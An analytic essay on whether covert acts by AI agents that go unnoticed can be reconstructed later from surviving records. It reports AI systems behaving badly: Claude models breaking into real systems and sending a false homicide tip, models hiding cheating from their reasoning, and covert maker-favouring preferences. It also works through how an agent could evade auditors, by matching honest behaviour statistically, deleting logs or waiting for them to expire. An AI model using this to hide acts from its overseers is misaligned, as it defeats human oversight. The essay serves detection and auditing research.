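# Whether an AI that goes unnoticed at the time can still be found out later

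## Being noticed at the time and being found out later

People can work out later what an AI system did, even if its actions alarmed nobody at the time. How often they succeed depends on which records survive, who reads them and why. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model, made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and nobody reacted. Anthropic discovered it in stored records on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

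Real-time notice means someone becomes suspicious during an act or immediately after it. Forensic reconstruction means using surviving records to work out afterwards which person or AI system acted, what they did, and when. The Philadelphia tip drew no real-time notice, and reconstruction began ten weeks later.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, make much the same distinction between live monitoring and forensic work on AI systems. Forensic investigators work after an incident, must produce findings that hold up when challenged in court or before a regulator, and can use only the material they can access. Much of that material comes from live monitoring, but engineers collect it to keep a service running, and few handle it as evidence.

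### Agents and the records of their work

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean an AI system that accomplishes tasks by interacting with the world on its own. Many agents are built around a language model, which produces text. Ordinary program code, called scaffolding, passes instructions to the model and carries out the commands it writes. A tool call is a command or request to another program, such as a browser, a database or a payment service.

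*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes part of a run in which an agent handles complaints for a simulated online shop. The agent issues a tool call for a refund of 26.55 on a late order, and the shop's software returns a refund number. The transcript of such a run stores all of the agent's inputs and outputs: the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the replies. In a real shop, the payment system would also record the refund in its log, which is an automatic record of events on that system. The log would be on a machine that the agent's developer might never see, so two organisations would hold evidence of the same refund.

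A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. It is the closest thing in a transcript to a statement of intent, but investigators have reasons to distrust it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that an agent's explanations of its actions were confidently wrong about a tenth of the time. Ezell and colleagues point to an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating. Outsiders seldom see the chain of thought, because public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and developers consider this text sensitive.

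### What each observer has to work with

Someone who is present while an agent works has little time, sees events from one position and usually has no specific suspicion to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that the developers rarely watched their agents in real time. When they did look, they glanced at the action log or the reasoning. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched partly because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly.

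Volume is a separate obstacle. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a setting where people had 2,493 interactions to oversee, far more than anyone could have reviewed as they happened. Reviewing them afterwards let the overseers skip most of them and focus on a selection. It also removed the pressure to decide at once.

A later examiner can read slowly, compare records and go back to the beginning. Most importantly, the examiner usually has a specific question, such as whether an agent reached the internet or where some money went. But the examiner has only the records that somebody kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the model's internal state, and the exact text it had when it acted, exist only briefly and that operators rarely save them. The provider may also have changed the model since then, in which case running it again proves little.

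Extra time doesn't guarantee a careful reading. The developers in the interviews talked more about review after the fact than about any other kind of oversight, but they had found ways to shorten it. Several took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes.

Canale and Soulis compared the two positions directly, with AI models as the observers. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed a back-office task and gave them to the same models in two roles. As an examiner, a model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed, and named one step and a better action. As a live supervisor, the model saw the run only up to the next irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, did not know how the run would end, and could step in once. The researchers then restored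 the simulated shop to the moment before the chosen step, substituted the new action and let the agent continue. The score is the agent's success rate after that change minus its success rate when they replayed its original action.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points as an examiner, among the better results, but 30.6 as a live supervisor, the lowest of the five. The gap of about 14.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The other three models that played both roles showed no significant gap.

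This is evidence that explaining a failure and stopping it are different skills, at least for one model. It is weaker evidence about suspicion. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in on all 62 failing runs and on only 3 of 25 runs that were going well, so it did anticipate trouble. But it tended to step in too early, typically by making the agent read another document, after which the agent was free to repeat its mistake. The agents had made honest errors and were hiding nothing. The examiners also knew from the start that something had gone wrong, whereas nobody knows that about an act that went unnoticed.

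### The five steps of a reconstruction

For a past act to be found out, five things have to happen in order. The act leaves a trace, meaning a lasting difference that could serve as evidence of it. The trace survives until someone needs it. Someone looks. Someone connects the trace with the act rather than dismissing it as routine business. Finally, other people accept the finding and attribute the act to the right actor.

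Each step has some probability of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and the chance that every step succeeds is the product of these probabilities. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Invented chance | Whole chain if this step alone rises to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The act leaves a trace | 0.95 | 10% (no change) |
| The trace survives | 0.7 | 13% |
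| Someone looks | 0.3 | 30% |
| Someone connects it with the act | 0.6 | 15% |
| Others accept and attribute the finding | 0.8 | 11% |

With these example figures, the chance that an act is found out later is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 10%, even though almost every act leaves a trace and most traces survive. The overall chance can't be higher than that of the least likely step, so better storage helps little if the records are rarely read.

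The example also assumes that someone looks at most once. A person watching live gets only one chance, but a lasting record can be read again in later years. If the chance that someone looks is 0.3 each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one look in three years is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The probability of the whole chain is then about 21%. The gain is smaller if records disappear during those years.

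Anthropic's searches in 2026 show how much can depend on the third step. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. The transcripts existed from then on, but Anthropic only began to search them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It had identified all three cases by the next day. The wait for a trigger (the event, tip or anomaly that makes someone start an investigation) lasted months, while reading the transcripts took about a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing themselves.

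Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before that summer the company had watched some high-risk tests live but had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The July search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An investigation that reports nothing may have failed at the third or fourth step, and an outsider can't distinguish either failure from a case where the AI did nothing wrong.

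### Discovery, course, and author and motive

"Found out" can mean three things. Investigators may discover that an act took place, establish what the actor did and in what order, or determine who did it and why. Evidence that is ample for one of these can be useless for another.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an imagined case to separate noticing harm at the time from finding its cause later. A financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised payment. Everyone can see that harm has occurred. The firm has the prompts, logs and tool calls, so it can reconstruct much of what happened. It cannot inspect the model to test whether somebody planted the behaviour in the training data, but the company that built the model can. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers has to infer the cause from them and will reach a weaker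 conclusion.

A complete record of an act may still not show who did it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records but did not know an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them.

An AI's motive is usually the last thing to be established, if at all. In July Anthropic described the three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been in a misconfigured test and believed that the real systems were part of it. A month later it added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The reasoning was motivated in that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The two accounts did not differ on the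 steps the models had taken, but Anthropic was still running experiments to find out why they had taken them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic was similarly tentative about the police tip, saying that the transcript suggested Claude was producing example content with no intent to deceive, but that this view might change.

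Discovery alone may be enough to end the scheme of an actor that wants to stay hidden. But motive matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a model again, and a transcript can establish what happened without establishing why.

### How much later investigation adds

One position is that later investigation is a separate, harder test. The person watching has only one set of information, so an actor that satisfies them may not satisfy someone who arrives months later with a specific question and another organisation's records. The break-ins of 2026 fit this view. Neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached had noticed anything at the time, but a directed search of the transcripts found three cases within a day.

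One can argue, however, that a later review is no more likely to catch the AI than observation at the time. If an act looked normal to a competent observer, the record of it will look normal too, and the later reader may have the same habits. The shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues support this, because an agent whose plan and test results look right would pass a hurried review as easily as a glance during the run. Three of the four models in the Canale and Soulis comparison also did about equally well in both roles, although those results are uncertain enough that there could still be a real difference.

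Which side is right depends on whether the later examiner has anything the live observer lacked. A similar reader who rereads the same transcript with no new question adds little, but a record from elsewhere or a definite suspicion can change the result completely. The claim that the later test is harder for the actor also assumes that someone carries it out, which happens only three times in ten in the invented example above.

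Another objection is that investigators may well find the act, but too late to matter. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". After the break-ins, Anthropic added a program to its tests that blocks suspicious actions before the tool call runs, which no later review can do. How much a delay matters depends on the harm done in the meantime, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers, including the false forms, as minimal. The late discovery of the tip still had an effect, since Anthropic told the police that it had shut down the automated test responsible and added a further check to future tests.

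## Theory: why past acts leave traces, and how traces are lost

Nobody can find out about a past act unless it left a trace that has survived. The best-known argument that traces are plentiful comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). Lewis wanted to explain why the future depends on what people do now while the past does not. Part of his answer was that the present contains far more evidence of past events than is needed to establish that they happened.

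### Lewis on the surplus of traces

Lewis defines a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, is sufficient for that fact. An event rarely has more than one determinant beforehand, though Lewis gives the exception of a death caused by two bullets piercing the victim's heart at the same moment. Afterwards, an event has a huge number of determinants, because its effects spread in many forms and many separate combinations of them would each be enough to establish that it happened. Lewis calls this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination.

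Suppose President Nixon presses the button for a nuclear attack and the signal fails in the wire. There is no war, but his fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger is travelling into space. Making the world exactly as it would have been if he had not pressed it takes a separate miracle for each kind of trace, since cooling the wire does not erase the tape. Preventing the traces in advance is no simpler, because the finger must leave no print, the recorder must fail, and every other trace must be blocked as well.

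Lewis also answered the objection that someone could have forged a trace. He said an investigator can add evidence that nobody had the means to forge it, and the enlarged set of evidence is sufficient again. But he conceded that most traces are too small, scattered or complicated for any human detective to read. His claim is about which traces exist, and it leaves open how much anyone can learn from them.

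### The smoking gun

In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the philosopher of science Carol Cleland uses the asymmetry to explain how geologists and palaeontologists work. A small part of the ash, pumice and basalt from a volcano is enough to show that it erupted, whereas predicting an eruption is much harder. She compares this to the difficulty of committing a perfect crime. The criminal has to undo each trace separately, because removing a flake of skin does not remove a footprint. The only easy way to prevent all the traces is to decide beforehand not to fire the gun.

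On Cleland's account, investigators of the past propose several rival explanations for the traces they have, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one of them explains better than the others. Her main case in Cleland (2011), *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, palaeontologists seriously considered disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanoes and a meteorite. Luis and Walter Alvarez then measured the metal iridium in the clay layer that marks the extinction, hoping only to learn how fast the clay had settled. The clay contained 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side.

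Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and common in many meteorites, but volcanoes can also bring it up from below. Geologists concluded that a meteorite was responsible because they also had grains of quartz with an unusual pattern of fractures, which they knew only from meteor craters and nuclear test sites. This established an impact, but not that it killed the dinosaurs. The fossil record was too coarse to date the extinctions closely, and most palaeontologists were persuaded only after years of more detailed work on shells and pollen.

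Turner objects in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that a surplus of traces doesn't ensure that investigators can choose between explanations. Turner adds in *Historical geology* (2013) that some research on the past involves no search for a smoking gun. Cleland accepts that the right explanation may never occur to anyone, and that a decisive trace may exist without anyone finding it. Her account still gives investigators a reason to keep looking when the first traces fit several explanations.

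### Could every trace be false?

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues against the claim that an event's traces guarantee that it happened. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 the egg is cooked, she remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has the scene on video. Elga assumes deterministic laws, so the complete state of the world at 8:05 fixes everything that came before.

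If we run the physics backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. This takes exact coordination among an enormous number of molecules. If we first shift a few molecules in the pan, the coordination fails, the disturbance spreads, and the egg stays in the pan, cooling and rotting as the calculation goes further back. In normal time order, a puddle of rotten slime slowly turned into a fresh fried egg without breaking any laws of physics. Gretta never cracked an egg in this history, yet her memory and the video still exist at 8:05.

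Elga therefore shows that the traces of an event, together with the laws of nature, don't entail that it happened. This is little help to someone hiding an act, because producing the same traces without the act would take what he calls a finely tuned conspiracy among particles. Albert, in *Time and Chance*, answers related puzzles in physics by proposing an extra law, the "past-hypothesis", about how the universe began. Cleland allows that a few traces may make an event only highly probable, but that is enough for investigators, and courts and auditors have never had more. The false traces they should worry about are ordinary ones, such as forged invoices.

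### How information about the past decays

Traces of an act can also be lost as time passes. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) measure the link between past and present by mutual information, which is how much, on average, observing one tells you about the other. They use a theorem called the data processing inequality. If an act affects the present only through an intermediate stage, the present can't contain more information about the act than that stage did.

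A second theorem concerns systems that move at random among a finite number of states. It applies if the probabilities stay fixed, every state can eventually lead to every other, the system doesn't move in a rigid cycle, and the next state depends only on the current one. Mutual information between past and present then shrinks exponentially towards zero.

Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1. At each step, a system in state 0 stays there with probability 0.96, and one in state 1 stays with probability 0.98. The strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Observing 0 after one step favours a past of 0 over a past of 1 by 0.96/0.02, or 48. By the convention they adopt, a ratio of 8 separates strong evidence from weak. The ratio falls to about 9 after five steps,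 4.5 after ten and 1.1 after fifty, which is close to the ratio of 1 at which the observation favours neither past.

Not every process meets the theorem's conditions. If a system can enter a state that it never leaves, some information about its past may last for ever. Copying also counteracts decay, so an old event with a hundred surviving descendants can be easier to infer than a recent one with two. Other processes erase the information completely in a finite time. In the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame physicists explore how well we can know the past*, the physicist Dervis Can Vural illustrates severe loss with a sugar cube, whose shape is very difficult to work out from a cup of sweet water.

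Cleland answers such worries by distinguishing degraded information from destroyed information. In one of her examples, geologists identified the crater from the impact that killed off the dinosaurs by measuring its effect on gravity from the air, although it lies under a kilometre of younger rock. Her examples show that people often give up on traces too early. They don't refute the mathematics, so Lewis's surplus can still shrink with every year an investigator waits.

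### Locard's maxim

Edmond Locard, who directed the police laboratory in Lyon, wrote in his 1939 manual that a lawbreaker cannot act without leaving traces of having been at the scene. *An Exchange in Locard’s Own Words (Part 1)* includes a translation of the passage. Many forensic scientists know his principle as "every contact leaves a trace", the wording in *Qualitative and semi‐quantitative primary and secondary transfer of metal traces*. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime applies it to computers in its teaching module *Digital evidence*.

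It is a working maxim, not a law of nature. No failed search could refute it, since the searcher may have missed something. It helps to stop people from giving up early. In his own instructions, Locard assumes that traces fade. He wants comparison prints taken from a suspect's shoes very quickly, because a few more days of wear can make the shoes unrecognisable. The International Association of Forensic Sciences was more guarded. Its 2021 Sydney Declaration, quoted in *Science serving justice*, defines traces as the remnants of past activities and adds that forensic science deals with "a continuum of uncertainties".

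### One unauthorised payment

Suppose an employee or AI agent with access to a company's payment software sends 4,800 to an outside account without approval. The lifetimes in the following table are rough assumptions about an ordinary company. The law and each organisation's retention rules set the actual lifetimes.

| Mark | Who controls it | Rough lifetime | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
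| Entry in the payer's ledger | The payer's finance staff | Years | That money left, and the stated reason |
| Record of the transfer | The payer's bank | Years | Amount, time and destination |
| Incoming credit | The recipient and its bank | Years at the bank | Who received the money |
| Entry in the access log | The payer's IT staff or software supplier | Weeks to months | Which user account acted, and when |
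| Confirmation email | Payer, recipient and their mail providers | Until a person or a rule deletes it | What the parties told each other |
| Tax record | Payer, recipient and tax authority | Years, starting months later | How the payer described the money |

The access log is the most useful of these records for identifying the actor, but it is also lost soonest. An investigator who starts a year later may therefore be able to trace the money exactly without finding out who sent it.

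Suppose the actor deletes the ledger entry. The company's books then show 4,800 more than its bank statement. If the software numbers its entries, one number is missing, and many systems also log the deletion, with the time and the user account. The actor could instead disguise the payment as a repair bill. That takes an invoice and perhaps a false supplier, and the invented cost then passes into the tax return. Each fix removes one discrepancy and creates a new record that somebody could check. In a physical example from Locard, a murderer partly rubs out his own footprints when he drags a body over them, but the victim's heels leave two lines in the earth.

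This can stop before the actor is caught, because a deletion can pass for housekeeping, and an actor who controls the log of deletions can edit that too. APS Physics' *Why We Can't Remember the Future* notes that erasing computer memory always increases entropy, but nobody could reconstruct a missing payment from a server's heat. The actor's main difficulty is that the bank, the recipient and the tax authority hold records outside the company's systems. The actor may only need to wait for the access log to be lost.

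### Losses that nobody intends

Most records disappear without a cover-up. A log with a fixed size replaces its oldest entries with new ones, so when activity is high, it covers a shorter period. Companies delete old email and logs on a schedule, to save money or protect privacy. On many disks, deleting a file only marks its space as free, so the contents remain until something overwrites them.

Resetting a machine to a standard starting state is more thorough. Sober and Steel point out that if several different pasts lead to the same present, we can't tell which one happened, even with perfect knowledge of the present. A complete reset is designed to leave the machine in the same state whatever happened before. Any remaining evidence is elsewhere, in a backup or on a machine that exchanged messages with this one.

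Other records are never made. The company may not have switched on the access log, or a manager may have approved a payment aloud in a corridor.

Even when a trace survives, noise can hide it. A payment of 4,800 is hard to pick out among thousands of similar ones, and later activity can obscure earlier activity. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* describes tests on the snap of a knife sheath. When DNA had arrived indirectly, the last person to handle the sheath was the main contributor in four of five profiles.

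A record can also survive intact but lose its meaning. Spichiger and Adelstein (2025), in *Preserving meaning of evidence from evolving systems*, argue that preserving the trace alone does not stop evidence from decaying when the system around it keeps changing. For example, an access log might show that an account used "permission 14", but investigators cannot tell what that permission allowed if the software has since changed and no one kept the old list of permissions.

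### From a surviving trace to a finding

If each of the six marks of the payment has an even chance of lasting until someone looks, and the losses are independent, the chance that all six vanish is 0.5⁶, or less than 2%. If the ledger, the access log and the email are on one server and are lost or kept together, the chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Complete erasure is unlikely in both cases, and the arguments of Lewis and Cleland support that much even after the objections.

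They don't ensure that the surviving traces answer the investigator's question. The bank's record is overwhelming evidence that the payment took place, but it would look much the same whether or not a manager had approved it, so its likelihood ratio for approval is close to 1. Sober and Steel find the same reasoning in Darwin, who saw that fins are weak evidence of shared ancestry between whales and fish because swimming animals tend to develop them anyway. An investigator could have five of the six marks and still have no sign of wrongdoing, and nothing in the theory of traces gives anyone a reason to open the ledger.

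## Theory: acts that each look legitimate

The unauthorised payment of 4,800 left discrepancies because the actor had no right to make it and had to disguise it. An actor with permission has an easier task. Suppose a company lets an AI agent choose between two suppliers, A and B, that charge the same and deliver equally well. The agent secretly prefers A. Whenever it picks A, it uses its own account to place an order the company wants, which creates no forged invoice or odd login for a later examiner to find.

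Each order is a legitimate-looking operation, meaning an act that uses permitted access in a normal way, so that no single record of it is unusual. Lewis's surplus of traces is little help here, because an honest choice of A would have left the same traces. However closely an expert studies one order, they will find only that the company bought something from an approved supplier. This is the best reason an actor could have for thinking that satisfying the people watching also makes it safe from people who investigate later.

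### The limit on every test

To state the argument exactly, let P be the probability distribution over the possible sets of records if the agent is honest, and let Q be the distribution if the agent is covertly favouring A. A test is any rule that sorts records into "suspicious" and "not suspicious". It can fail by flagging an honest agent (a false alarm) or by clearing a covert one (a miss).

If P and Q are identical, every test flags honest and covert agents equally often, however much time, skill or computing power the examiner has. A test that flags 30% of covert agents also flags 30% of honest ones, so it is no better than picking 30% of agents at random.

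Usually the distributions differ slightly. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events E, of |P(E) − Q(E)|

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same records. Suppose a test flags the records in some set E. Its false alarm rate is P(E) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(E), so the two add up to 1 − [Q(E) − P(E)]. The part in brackets can't exceed TV, so the error rates of any test add up to at least 1 − TV. A test that flags records whenever they are more probable under Q than under P reaches this limit. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this result, known as Le Cam's lemma, to telling a language model's text from a person's.

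If an honest agent picks A 50% of the time and the covert one 52%, the total variation distance (TV) for one order is 0.02. The error rates then add up to at least 0.98, compared with 1 for guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the same distance to limit the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one. That chance is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.52 when TV is 0.02.

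The limit holds even for methods nobody has invented yet, so an actor that matched honest behaviour perfectly would not have to predict future techniques. But the limit applies only to the records included in P and Q. If an examiner obtains another record, such as the agent's transcript or A's accounts, the distance between P and Q can grow but can't shrink. To be sure of escaping detection, the actor would have to match honest behaviour in every record anyone might later compare, including records it doesn't know about.

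### Small differences add up

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that investigators often have more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the samples are independent and the distance for one sample is above zero, the distance for the whole collection rises towards 1 as the collection grows.

The supplier example shows how quickly this happens. Over n orders, an honest agent picks A 0.5n times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. The covert agent picks A 0.52n times on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.52 × 0.48 × n), or about 0.4996√n. For large n both counts roughly follow a normal distribution, in which 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average and 5% lie more than 1.645 below it. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, the auditor needs a cut-off that is 1.645 standard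 deviations above the honest average and 1.645 below the covert one:

0.5n + 1.645 × 0.5√n = 0.52n − 1.645 × 0.4996√n

√n = 1.645 × (0.5 + 0.4996) / 0.02 ≈ 82.2

n ≈ 6,760

So the auditor needs about 6,800 orders and should become suspicious if A won more than about 51% of them. The following table gives the error rates for other numbers of orders, with each cut-off set to make the two kinds of error equally likely.

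| Orders examined | Working time at fifty a day | Chance of each kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | 44% |
| 250 | One week | 38% |
| 1,000 | Four weeks | 26% |
| 6,760 | 27 weeks | 5% |
| 12,500 | 50 weeks | 1.3% |

A supervisor who judges each day separately has almost no chance of detecting the preference, because it adds one order a day to A's total, while luck typically moves that total by three or four. An auditor with a year of records can be fairly sure whether the preference exists, because the auditor can add the days together. A supervisor who kept a running total could do the same, but A would gain about 135 extra orders before the error rates fell to 5%.

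Pooling records is faster. If a hundred companies use copies of the same model and each copy places fifty orders a day, they produce 6,760 orders in less than two days. This works only if someone can see all the companies' records, the copies share the preference, and their decisions are reasonably independent. If every copy gives the same answer to the same case, a hundred answers provide little more evidence than one.

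The number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the distance, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, so telling 51% from 50% takes about 27,000 orders. But some differences of the same size are much easier to find. If the covert agent produced, in 2% of cases, a record that an honest agent never produces, the distance would again be 0.02, but about 150 orders would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such record, with no false alarms. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) therefore uses a different measure, the Hellinger divergence, which reflects how many samples an examiner needs.

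Researchers have found small preferences of this kind in real models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models treat controversies about their makers with how they treat those about other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored +0.031 in its maker's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.053, so the preference is probably real. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored +0.017, but the interval included zero.

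DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, showed a larger effect. It wrote insecure code in 19% of ordinary cases, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the rate rose to 27.2% when the researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. One insecure program would not reveal the increase, since the model writes one in about every five attempts anyway. By the calculation above, an auditor who already knew the 19% rate would need about 280 programs to detect it. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each under 121 wordings, which makes 250 programs per wording and 30,250 in total, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. They could also choose the wording and run the model again, whereas an auditor of old records has only the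 cases that happened to arise.

### Outcomes have records too

An agent favours company A over company B because it wants something to change, such as A's income. If that happens, A's sales rise, B's fall, and both companies' banks and tax authorities hold figures that the agent can't edit. Even if the choices look innocent, an investigator can work backwards from the results.

By the definition of total variation distance, the covert agent can't raise the probability of any recorded outcome by more than that distance. If the distance is 0.02 for each order, the agent can raise A's chance of winning an order by at most two percentage points. If the distance is zero, the agent is perfectly concealed in those records, but it also has no effect on how often anything in them happens.

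The actor may still escape detection if nobody records the outcome it wants, or if only the beneficiary does. The outcome may also not have happened yet, if the actor is only keeping its access for later use. Even a recorded outcome may have an ordinary explanation, since suppliers gain and lose business all the time. But unintended side effects can help the investigator. An engineer discovered the xz backdoor, hidden code in widely used software, because logins had become slower.

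### What the auditor has to know

The figure of 6,760 orders applies when the auditor already suspects a preference for A. An auditor without a specific suspicion might check 200 possible preferences. With a 5% false alarm rate for each test, about ten of them would look suspicious even if the agent were honest. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% raises the number of orders needed for each preference to about 16,400. That number is manageable, but the tests only cover preferences on the auditor's list.

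*Distill to Detect* (2026) shows how narrow such a list can be. The researchers planted harmless preferences in models, such as a liking for owls or Fanta, and had an automated auditor question the models to find them. The auditing tool's standard judge scored conversations on 38 dimensions, but none of them rewarded finding a harmless preference. The researchers had to replace the judge with one that looked for preferences, and told the auditor that a preference existed.

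The auditor also has to know how an honest agent would have behaved. An honest agent might also give A 52% of orders because A delivers faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with a short program that audits an artificial log of an agent's decisions about people. The program checks whether people whom the agent took to be women received unfavourable decisions more often, then repeats the comparison among people with similar risk scores. An auditor of the supplier choices could compare orders with similar prices and delivery times, if somebody had recorded them. This comparison could also catch an agent that gave A the wrong orders but no more orders than an honest agent would have.

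Another way to find the honest rate is to observe the same model when it has nothing to gain. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models advise a user considering a job offer. When one of the employers is the model's own maker, the paper counts how often the advice favours the maker, relative to the model's median advice in other versions of the case. This works only if the same preference doesn't affect the advice in those other versions.

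Small mistakes about honest behaviour can ruin the test. Suppose the auditor knows only that an honest agent would pick A between 49% and 51% of the time. The gap to 52% is now one point, so the auditor needs about 27,000 orders. If an honest agent might pick A 52% of the time, no number of orders is enough. Suppose instead that the auditor assumes an honest rate of 50% and sets the cut-off at 51%, but the real rate is 51.5%. Longer records then make false accusations more likely, until the auditor accuses every honest agent.

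Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that even a test designed to tolerate some uncertainty can fail completely if the auditor slightly underestimates that uncertainty. For some distributions, the test's error rates add up to nearly 1 as the samples increase. The auditor can allow for more uncertainty, but in some cases this greatly increases the number of samples needed. These cases are specially constructed, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

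### A single decisive act

An agent that needs to act only once leaves no series of acts to analyse. Suppose it awards one ten-year contract, and that an honest agent would choose bidder A half the time while a covert agent would always choose A. The choice of A is then twice as probable if the agent is covert, and this ratio of 2 is far below the 8 that Sober and Steel use as the threshold for strong evidence. Waiting for years will not change the ratio unless another record turns up.

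How well an act is protected from later detection depends on how ordinary it is. If only one honest agent in a hundred would have made the same choice, the likelihood ratio is 100, and a single record is strong evidence. A decisive act is safe from this kind of test only if an honest agent could easily have done the same.

With an AI system, an investigator may be able to create the missing series by putting the same model in the same position many times. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) argues that even logs that seem comprehensive may cover too few of the situations an auditor cares about. Its method adds tests in situations that the agent will often face but the logs cover poorly, and it estimated performance better than methods that used logs alone. It was designed to measure how well an agent would do its job, not to catch one hiding something. A model that behaved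 differently when it recognised a test could still mislead the investigator, and the operator may no longer have the version that made the decision.

### Evidence of the act and evidence of intent

When an actor stays within its permissions, the log usually shows what it did but not why. A long series of choices can establish that the agent favoured A, but a habit picked up in training would produce the same 52% as a plan to enrich the supplier. In the DeepSeek case, the insecure code is well documented, but TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* describes the pattern as possibly an unplanned side effect of training.

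*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes two agents that give the same honest answer, one after considering deceiving its evaluators and the other without ever considering it. No test on the answers can separate them, but a transcript that includes the reasoning might. In *Value Leakage*, Claude Fable 5 often mentioned a possible conflict of interest, both in its chain of thought and in its answer, when the company offering the job was its maker. An actor that wanted to hide its motive would have a reason to leave out such remarks, so their absence is only weak evidence of innocence.

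### Intruders who use the victim's own tools

Human intruders pose a version of this problem in computer security. Some install little or no malicious software and instead use the tools already on the victim's machines, which specialists call "living off the land". Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, is a prominent example. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes the group's intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group relied mainly on valid accounts, and investigators found signs that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

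This is good evidence that mostly normal-looking activity can go unnoticed for a long time. But the group also broke in through software flaws, stole passwords and deleted some logs, so not every step was permitted. Some of those steps left traces. In one intrusion, a firewall's crash logs contained evidence of the original attack, and in another, a server's command history showed that someone had exported the record of logins. An AI agent with an account from its operator would not need to break in, so it could leave fewer traces.

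Volt Typhoon also shows the gap in the argument from outcomes. The group did little once inside, so the victims had no damage to investigate. The agencies concluded that it was holding its access for use in a future crisis or conflict.

CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) explains why defenders miss such intruders. Standard logging settings record too little detail, and a small amount of hostile activity is hard to find in very large logs. Many organisations also lack a baseline description of what each account, tool and connection normally does. CISA's own test teams often used these techniques in authorised attacks on networks, and the defenders rarely detected them.

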